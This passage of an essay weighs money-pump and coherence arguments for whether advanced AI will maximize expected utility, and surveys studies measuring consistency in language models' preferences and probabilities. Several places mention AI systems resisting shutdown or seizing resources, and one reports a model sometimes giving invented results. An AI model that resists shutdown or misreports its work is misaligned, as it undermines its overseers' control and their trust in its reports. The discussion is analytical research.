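Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help. She isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. No utility function fits her preferences.

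A dealer might try to exploit her by swapping her egg for the album, then offering the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they cost her a dollar. She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After the first trade, she would refuse to buy the egg back, because having the egg minus a dollar is worse than having kept the egg.

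This rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as she knows which offers are coming and her definite preferences are transitive. Suppose she has given up the egg, and the rule now forbids the option she likes best because it is worse than the egg. Her other options must be even worse, so she would have seen in advance that giving up the egg could only leave her worse off, and she would have kept it.

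The rule needs amending for games of chance. If she turns down $50 for a coin flip that pays $200 or nothing and then loses, the rule, taken literally, would make her refuse a $40 consolation prize. Even so, the example shows that an agent can avoid this money pump without a utility function.

### The defense of money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. He finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

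A common objection to money-pump arguments is that a sensible agent would foresee the pump. The man at Yudkowsky's switch could refuse to pay the first penny because he knows he would later pay to undo the change. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats simple pumps, but he designs others that work even on agents who have it. One of his examples is an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because that difference in pay is $1,000.

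Suppose she holds the offer of a full professorship, and the dean announces three steps in advance:

- She can pay $20 now to settle on the full professorship.
- If she doesn't, she can take the associate post.
- If she declines that too, she can take the assistant post or keep the full professorship for free.

She reasons backward. At the last step, she would take the assistant post. At the middle step, she would therefore in effect be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So she is now choosing between associate and a full professorship that costs $20, and she pays. Even with foresight, she ends up paying $20 for a full professorship she could have kept for nothing.

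This pump works on circular preferences, which the woman with the egg doesn't have. Gustafsson describes another pump for incomplete preferences, but it assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. On that assumption, having once held the egg gives the woman no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley replies that this assumption concerns how agents ought to choose, whereas the argument about AI depends on predicting how machines will choose. A machine that keeps a record of what it has turned down can follow the woman's rule. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply directly to an agent with incomplete preferences.

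A commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that a very powerful AI might obey the axioms everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, it would have no utility function, but it could be just as dangerous as one that did. This is a fair reply to anyone reassured by the missing theorem alone. Defenders of the argument instead need to show that the gaps and inconsistencies in an AI's preferences will shrink until they hardly matter.

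### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to what people infer from the conclusion. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

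Any behavior maximizes some utility function, because we can define one that gives the agent 1 at every step for doing what it does and less for doing anything else. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Knowing that an AI's behavior fits some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will seize resources or resist shutdown.

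Thornley holds that some agents fit no utility function, while Shah holds that every agent fits one. Both can be right, because Thornley means utility over ordinary goods and Shah means utility over complete histories of the world. The woman with the egg has no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars, but some function over complete histories fits whatever she does. Both readings weaken the argument from sure losses, because an agent can avoid sure losses without a utility function over ordinary goods, and a utility function over complete histories is compatible with any behavior.

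Gustafsson lets a theorist treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. He argues that "the egg minus a dollar, when I could have kept the egg" isn't relevantly different from "the egg minus a dollar". This restriction gives the axioms content again as standards of rationality, but we can't use it to predict what a particular machine will care about.

Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that Shah's argument is technically sound but overlooks that an agent *usefully* described as a maximizer will also seem to have goals. A utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it predicts nothing we didn't already know. By contrast, "win at chess" is a short description that helps predict a strong program's moves in positions it has never played.

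Shah argues against the claim that intelligence by itself implies having goals. He separately considers the argument that people are likely to build AI systems with goals. That argument seems much stronger, because developers train models by rewarding results, such as code that passes its tests. But it depends on how people train AI, not on the axioms of expected utility.

### Coherence as a pressure

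In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues that Shah's objection is weaker than it seems, because coherence can make some kinds of behavior more likely even if it rules none out completely. She describes three ways this could happen: an agent may correct its own conflicting preferences, designers or a selection process may favor consistent agents, and consistent agents may beat inconsistent ones in competition.

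Grace describes a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one that includes morning classes for $7, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, such as one that values agreeing to things. But if the assistant internally favors both better memberships and saving money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, and both it and its user have a reason to fix the problem.

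Grace expects such corrections to produce an agent similar to the old one but less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on about 12 than to develop an unrelated goal. It will also pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less.

She doesn't claim that this pressure is strong enough to make advanced AI consistent. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't made people consistent, as the Allais choices show.

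### The argument from human experts

Human experts can reach the top of their fields without being strictly coherent. Some of the Chicago traders violated independence, most superforecasters failed at least one textbook probability problem, and Tiger Woods putted worse for birdie than for par.

This argument is sound, but it applies only to performance up to the level people have reached. It also doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless, since the bias in putting adds strokes to golfers' scores.

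Libratus beat four leading poker specialists partly by calculating expected winnings far more precisely than they could. The best machines may therefore outperform the best people because they maximize more accurately. But Libratus maximized chips in one game. It had no preferences between money and leisure, or between poker and chess, that could be consistent or inconsistent.

Chess programs have been much stronger than any human for many years without trying, as Omohundro's robot would, to prevent anyone from switching them off. They search only through legal chess moves, so they never consider protecting their power supply. Omohundro was describing systems that can model the world outside the board, so these programs aren't counterexamples to his argument, but they do show that superhuman chess doesn't require such a model.

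*Stronger rivals may punish smaller errors.* The experienced players lost almost nothing by bluffing too often in the four-card poker game. Against an opponent who noticed and always called, each excess bluff would have lost them a third of a chip on average. An AI model could lose more, because thousands of identical copies may be running at once. Someone who found a money pump that worked on one copy could probably use it on the others, and could automate the search for it.

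This could make consistency more valuable for AI than for people, but only where an inconsistency causes a loss and a rival can find it. In the experiments on preference reversals, people mostly stopped making the error after a few rounds of exploitation, without having to make the rest of their preferences consistent. An AI could likewise refuse suspicious trades, or follow a rule like the one that protects the egg's owner.

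*People can't rewrite themselves.* A golfer may know about the bias in his putting and still be unable to remove it, whereas an AI might be able to edit its own code or choose its own training. Grace notes that computers have quickly achieved things that took human evolution a very long time, so human inconsistency is weak evidence about machines. However, finding every inconsistency would take enormous computation. A system would also need a reason to resolve each conflict one way rather than another. Someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings go in a circle can adopt any of six strict rankings, and all six avoid money pumps equally well. If an incomplete preference never leads to a loss, the system may have no reason to change it.

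### When one system does many tasks

The distinction between maximizing within a task and maximizing overall is clearest for a poker program, which has only one task. A general-purpose AI has many tasks, which may compete for the same resources. Omohundro illustrated this problem with the example of a robot that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how much each matters.

Suppose the robot moves an hour of computing time from chess to checkers in the morning, losing three chess wins and gaining one checkers win. In the afternoon, it moves an hour back, losing one checkers win and gaining two chess wins. Over the day, it has lost one chess win and gained no checkers wins. A system that traded off wins in the two games at a constant rate would have avoided this loss, so a system that divides its own resources among many tasks does face pressure toward overall consistency.

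Many systems don't divide their own resources in this way. An AI assistant may book the cheapest flight for one client and the most comfortable flight for another. Its choices fit no single exchange rate between money and comfort, but it may be serving each client perfectly. Applying one rate to every client would make it more consistent but less useful. The pressure to be consistent should be greater on an AI that runs a company for years with its own budget, because its decisions in January affect what it can afford in June.

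### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Developers could also make AI systems more consistent on purpose. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes giving a model many artificial choice problems and calculating how far its answers depart from the axioms. Developers could report the result as a test score or use it as a penalty in training. They would not need human-labeled answers, because the method compares the model's answers only with one another.

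Andrews describes three penalties.

*The size of the best Dutch book.* The model states probabilities for related events, and a program finds the set of bets that guarantees the largest profit against them for each dollar staked. For events E₁ to Eₙ with stated probabilities pᵢ, the program chooses stakes bᵢ to maximize the smallest value, over all possible states of the world, of

Σ bᵢ × (1 if Eᵢ happens, otherwise 0, minus pᵢ)

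where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. A model that gives rain and no rain a 60 percent chance each gets a penalty of 0.10. A bettor who stakes half a dollar against each event loses 20 cents on the one that happens and gains 30 cents on the other.

The model divides budgets among goods at different prices, and its penalty is 1 minus its score on the consistency index (CCEI). The shopper with the apples and pears scored 0.80, so his penalty would be 0.20.

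*The distance from subjective expected utility.* The model divides its money between securities that pay off in different circumstances, and the program checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing returns could explain all of its choices. Suppose it can buy one security that pays if tomorrow is wet and another that pays if tomorrow is dry:

| | Budget | Price of wet | Price of dry | Wet bought | Dry bought |
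| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First round | $10 | $2 | $1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second round | $100 | $1 | $2 | 20 | 40 |

These choices pass the consistency test because the larger purchase wasn't affordable in the first round. But buying more of the wet security at twice the price makes sense only if wet weather is at least twice as likely as dry, and the second round implies the opposite. Andrews scores this by ignoring differences between payoffs below a certain ratio and raising that threshold until the contradiction disappears. Here the larger payoff in each round is twice the smaller, so the score is 0.5 and the penalty is also 0.5.

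Andrews would also word the same problem in different ways and penalize the model for inconsistent answers. A second AI could search for problems that expose the most violations. The paper is a proposal and reports no training run of its own, so it doesn't show how well the penalties would work or whether they would improve performance.

Even a penalty of zero would show only that *some* probabilities and *some* utility function explain the model's answers, not which objective the model pursues. Andrews warns that both could be terrible. A financial adviser that consistently tried to maximize its clients' losses could pass all three tests. Developers would still need other methods to make a model's beliefs accurate and its goals acceptable.

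Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster or grocery shopper, and testing consistency only within that role. He doubts that a model's probabilities should have to agree across roles. A model could therefore pass with one utility function as a shopper and another as an investor, without having a single utility function that covers both.

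## Do AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

More capable AI models are more consistent on some tests but not on others, and letting a model reason before it answers often improves consistency more than making it larger. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models for circular preferences, contradictory probabilities and choices that shift when an irrelevant option appears. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

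### Can one ranking predict a model's choices?

The best-known evidence that consistency grows with capability comes from a test of 23 language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, to get a probability for each choice.

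They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of ½. The AI should choose the first over the second 84 percent of the time, the second over the third 84 percent of the time, and the first over the third 98 percent of the time. If it chose the first over the third only half the time, no set of utilities would fit its choices well.

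The fitted utilities were better at predicting the choices of more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) became rarer as scores rose, and fell below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in 25 percent of triples.

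Larger models also followed expected utility more closely. The value they placed on a lottery, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, was closer to the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities. For example, the utility it assigned to a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities it assigned to individual Democrats winning, weighted by its estimates of their chances.

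The link between these preferences and behavior was weaker. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. The 500 outcomes were also imaginary, so a model gave up nothing by choosing one over another.

One result suggests that larger models may be less consistent when choosing between earlier and later payments. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. Larger models' answers better fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a payment t years away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt. A curve like this produces the reversals that most of the Canadians in the study by Berg and colleagues made at least once. With k at 0.22, someone would choose $65 today over $78 in one year (worth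 about $64 now), but would choose $78 in two years (about $54) over $65 in one year (about $53). Mazeika and colleagues tested only choices in which the earlier payment was immediate, so they did not observe the reversal itself.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists usually trust choices more when they have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, mostly taken from Quora, and then answered the one it had chosen. In another, it chose between two professional tasks and started the one it had chosen. The researchers stopped the professional tasks early to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

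On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and their frequency. More capable models also had stronger preferences, which may explain part of the trend. A model with only weak preferences about which question to answer will choose almost at random, and random choices are often circular.

Another part of the trend comes from *position bias*, a tendency to pick whichever option appears first (or second). A model that always picks the first option may choose a question about computers over one about cooking, cooking over history, and history over computers, just because of the order in which the options appeared. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with a strong position bias, the correlation for Quora questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional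 tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because a circular preference is incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable for a user who has to rely on a single answer. But learning to ignore the order in which two options appear is different from developing a more unified set of values. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes much of the order bias before any check for circular preferences.

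### More of a good thing

A utility function may fit one set of choices but fail to predict new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying the amounts within an outcome. If a model prefers protecting 100 hectares of forest to building a museum, it should also prefer protecting 200 hectares to building the museum. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger variations of each, for seven versions in order of strength.

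The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. As the steps get better, the share of comparisons they win against any given statement should never fall. Across 16 versions of various models, an average of only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences met this standard. Yet when models were asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 percent of the time. The Chicago traders also seemed more consistent when they saw both Allais choices together.

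The researchers ran several models with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows the percentage of sequences without a reversal.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
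| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model scored higher with reasoning than either of the larger ones did without it, and the middle model scored higher than the largest both with and without reasoning. GLM-4.5, however, scored lower with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with it.

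The standard is very strict about small reversals but lenient about flat responses. A model fails if it chooses one step ten times out of 20 and the next step nine times, even if everything else is in order. But a model that chooses every step of the ladder 20 times out of 20 passes, even though it may be ignoring the amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its results were notably flat when averaged across ladders, so part of its lead may come from giving the same answer whatever the amount. On average, the closest sequence without reversals explained about 93 percent of the variation in a set of results, so most models roughly follow the amounts, with small reversals. These results are good evidence against near-perfect coherence, but a less reliable guide to which models are most coherent.

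### Gambles and irrelevant options

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, using sets of questions on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

They then gave one small reasoning model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the kind of choices economists give people. The model took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than the certain sum. It hardly distorted probabilities and showed little sign of loss aversion. By Rabin's argument, this is how an expected utility maximizer should treat small stakes. By comparison, only 56 percent of the Chicago traders chose the option with the higher expected value both times.

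The model departed from this pattern when the odds were unknown. It strongly preferred a gamble with a 50 percent chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. That can be consistent with expected utility if the model assigns the unknown gamble a lower chance of winning. But suppose an urn contains only red and black balls, and someone would rather bet on a fair coin than on drawing either color. This person must think that each color has a chance below 50 percent, which is incoherent because the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

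A short prompt could also change the model's attitude to risk, which was even-handed by default. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to simulate mild fear, it refused every gamble, however favorable. Fear makes people more cautious too, but usually not to this extent. People who use such a model for financial decisions would need to know how it responds to the whole prompt, including the emotional tone.

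*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models that answered without reasoning. Each model chose between investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, by writing a single letter. All 12 avoided portfolios with a lower return and higher risk than another on offer. Their choices were also nearly always transitive. Every model scored between 0.96 and 1 on transitivity except Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.86.

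The models did much worse at ignoring an inferior third portfolio. Suppose a model chooses portfolio A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, a ratio of four to one. Adding a portfolio C that is clearly worse than one of them shouldn't change that ratio. Economists call this requirement *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it differs from the independence axiom that Allais attacked. On a scale where 1 means that the ratio stays the same, the models scored from 0.12 to 0.92.

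Larger models were no better at this. In each of the three pairs of models from the same generation of one family, the larger model scored lower:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that making a model larger fixes the problem. The practical effect is limited because the extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred A to B, not which one it preferred. A model that chooses A 95 percent of the time can drop to 85 percent and still usually choose A. But if it originally chose A only 52 percent of the time, an irrelevant option could easily make B the more common choice.

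Every model was risk-averse, to a degree that varied by company. This doesn't contradict the result for Qwen3, because a household's annual investments are large enough to justify caution. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a target level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level. Developers can therefore both measure this preference and deliberately change it.

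### Betting against a model's probabilities

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested Andrews's earlier proposal to score a model by the best Dutch book against it. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 overlapping questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

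In one especially incoherent set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, gave these probabilities for the return, measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The last figure should equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell the model a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, or about 1.1 cents for every dollar of tickets traded.

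The average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the smallest change that would make a model's answers coherent. On average, that means moving probabilities by up to about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and up to about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

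Models with more coherent forecasts also made more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91, a much stronger link than researchers have found in people. Some of the models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, which may have affected their accuracy scores. Every model also received the same data, so differences in coherence and accuracy may both come from how carefully a model handled 60 numbers.

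Newer models weren't necessarily more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first, ahead of the much newer Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for closer study because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. They used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking partly reflects how much each model reasoned.

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking made irrelevant remarks, such as mentioning having had coffee or a phone battery at 70 percent. Incoherence rose most when the person expressed optimism about the stock or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases. The contradictions were between its answers to different questions.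 Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the incoherence almost to zero.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar difference with questions about politics, the economy and other future events. When three models answered related questions in separate conversations, a bettor could have made a Dutch book against them in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, a model could see its earlier answers and usually make the next one agree with them. The rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model.

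They also tested how well models revise their beliefs. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments, using probabilities the researchers supplied. Without reasoning, the models soon drifted far from Bayes' rule, and their final success rates were at least 30 percent below those of a program that applied the rule exactly. With reasoning, newer models came close to the right probabilities, and the best one matched the program's results.

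A harder version required calculations that have no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but it could not run one and sometimes reported invented results. Once it could write and run code, it came close to the exact program. These experiments connect incoherence to worse performance more directly than most studies of people do, because the researchers could turn reasoning and tools on or off. But reasoning and tools both improve calculation in general, so the better results may not have come from greater coherence.

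### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that greater intelligence tends to make behavior less coherent. He asked a small group of scientists he knew to rank animals, well-known people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and asked others to rank the same list by coherence. Within each category, entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

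The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They had to consider, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior. A sea anemone may seem coherent by that standard because it does so little. People may also see an intelligent agent as incoherent when they don't understand its plans, or when it has many goals that it balances well.

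Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much individual answers differ from that average. They call variance divided by total error "error incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10:

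| Answers | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 12 | 4 | 0% |
| 8 half the time, 12 half the time | 4 | 100% |
| 9.9 half the time, 10.1 half the time | 0.01 | 100% |

They were interested in this share because of worries about AI with the wrong goals. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal should make mostly the same errors every time. If a system's errors are mostly random, its failures should look more like industrial accidents.

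They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, but much more capable ones have since replaced them. The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the share was higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar.

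Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error due to variance, and Hägele and colleagues describe the overall relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". On easy general-knowledge questions, the share was lower in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, where small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

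The last row of the table shows the critics' main objection. A nearly perfect system can score 100 percent on error incoherence, because the measure ignores how large the errors are. A broken program that always answers 12 scores 0 percent, which counts as perfectly coherent. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a system behaves erratically most of the time or pursues its goals ineffectively when it succeeds. Defenders can reply that small random errors are still less worrying than small errors that all push in the same direction. That is true, but it isn't a reason to expect a very capable system to lack stable goals.

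*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments also fit an explanation that doesn't depend on which models were tested, so they can't support conclusions about those models. The measure also needs a right answer for every question. In poker, the best play may be to bluff with a certain hand half the time, so a player who varies between bluffing and folding isn't making an error.

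These results seem to conflict with the studies in which reasoning improved consistency, but the comparisons were different. The other studies mostly compared the same model with reasoning turned on and off. Hägele and colleagues mainly compared long and short reasoning by models that always reasoned, and a long chain of reasoning may just be a sign that the model is struggling. When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They also found that averaging several attempts at the same question reduced variance, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging is hard to do when an AI is acting in the world and can't take back its first attempt.

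### Which tests resemble those given to human experts?

"Coherence" has a different meaning in almost every one of these studies. Some of the tests have close counterparts in experiments on people:

| Study of AI models | What counts as inconsistent | Closest test of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices that no set of utilities predicts | Scoring students' choices from 50 budgets |
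| Wang and colleagues | Circular preferences between tasks | Searches for intransitive choices |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A better version of an outcome winning less often | Card dealers' separate offers for larger and smaller sets |
| Tak and colleagues | Violations of the four axioms | Allais choices given to Chicago traders |
| Buchanan and Foster | A useless third option changing the odds between two others | Research on preferences that shift when a third option appears |
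| Andrews and Sarkar | Probabilities open to a Dutch book | NATO officials' answers to opposite statements |
| Filbry and colleagues | Probabilities open to a Dutch book, or revised wrongly | Superforecasters' Bayes' rule problems |
| Hägele and colleagues | The share of error due to variance | The division of forecasting error into bias, information and noise |

The experiments by Tak and colleagues most resemble those on traders, because they use the same kinds of gambles and test the same axioms. The protein task is closest to the problems on which most superforecasters failed to apply Bayes' rule. Recent models that use reasoning do this kind of calculation well, and they probably beat most human experts on problems that supply all the numbers.

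The NATO officials can also be roughly compared with the models on Dutch books. The officials' average probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to 110 percent, so each would have to fall by five percentage points to become coherent. That is 0.05 on the scale that Andrews and Sarkar use, which falls between the best and worst models. The officials answered much more varied questions, and each of them saw only one side of a pair. On the other hand, the models had 14 related questions, which left more room for contradictions than the officials' two.

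The studies by Mazeika, Wang and Ajayi are hard to compare with research on human experts. Nobody has asked traders or poker professionals to rank 500 imaginary events, so a low rate of circular preferences doesn't show that a model is more consistent than a human expert. Wang and colleagues mention the lack of a human comparison as a limitation of their work.

Like the experiments on people, most of these tests cover a single kind of choice in a short session. Maximizing expected utility overall would require a model's answers to agree across tasks and occasions, and the experiments with separate conversations come closest to testing that. A model in a new conversation usually can't see what it said before, whereas a person can at least remember making last week's forecast. Filbry and colleagues suggest giving AI systems that do scientific work an explicit record of their current probabilities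 to carry from one conversation to the next.
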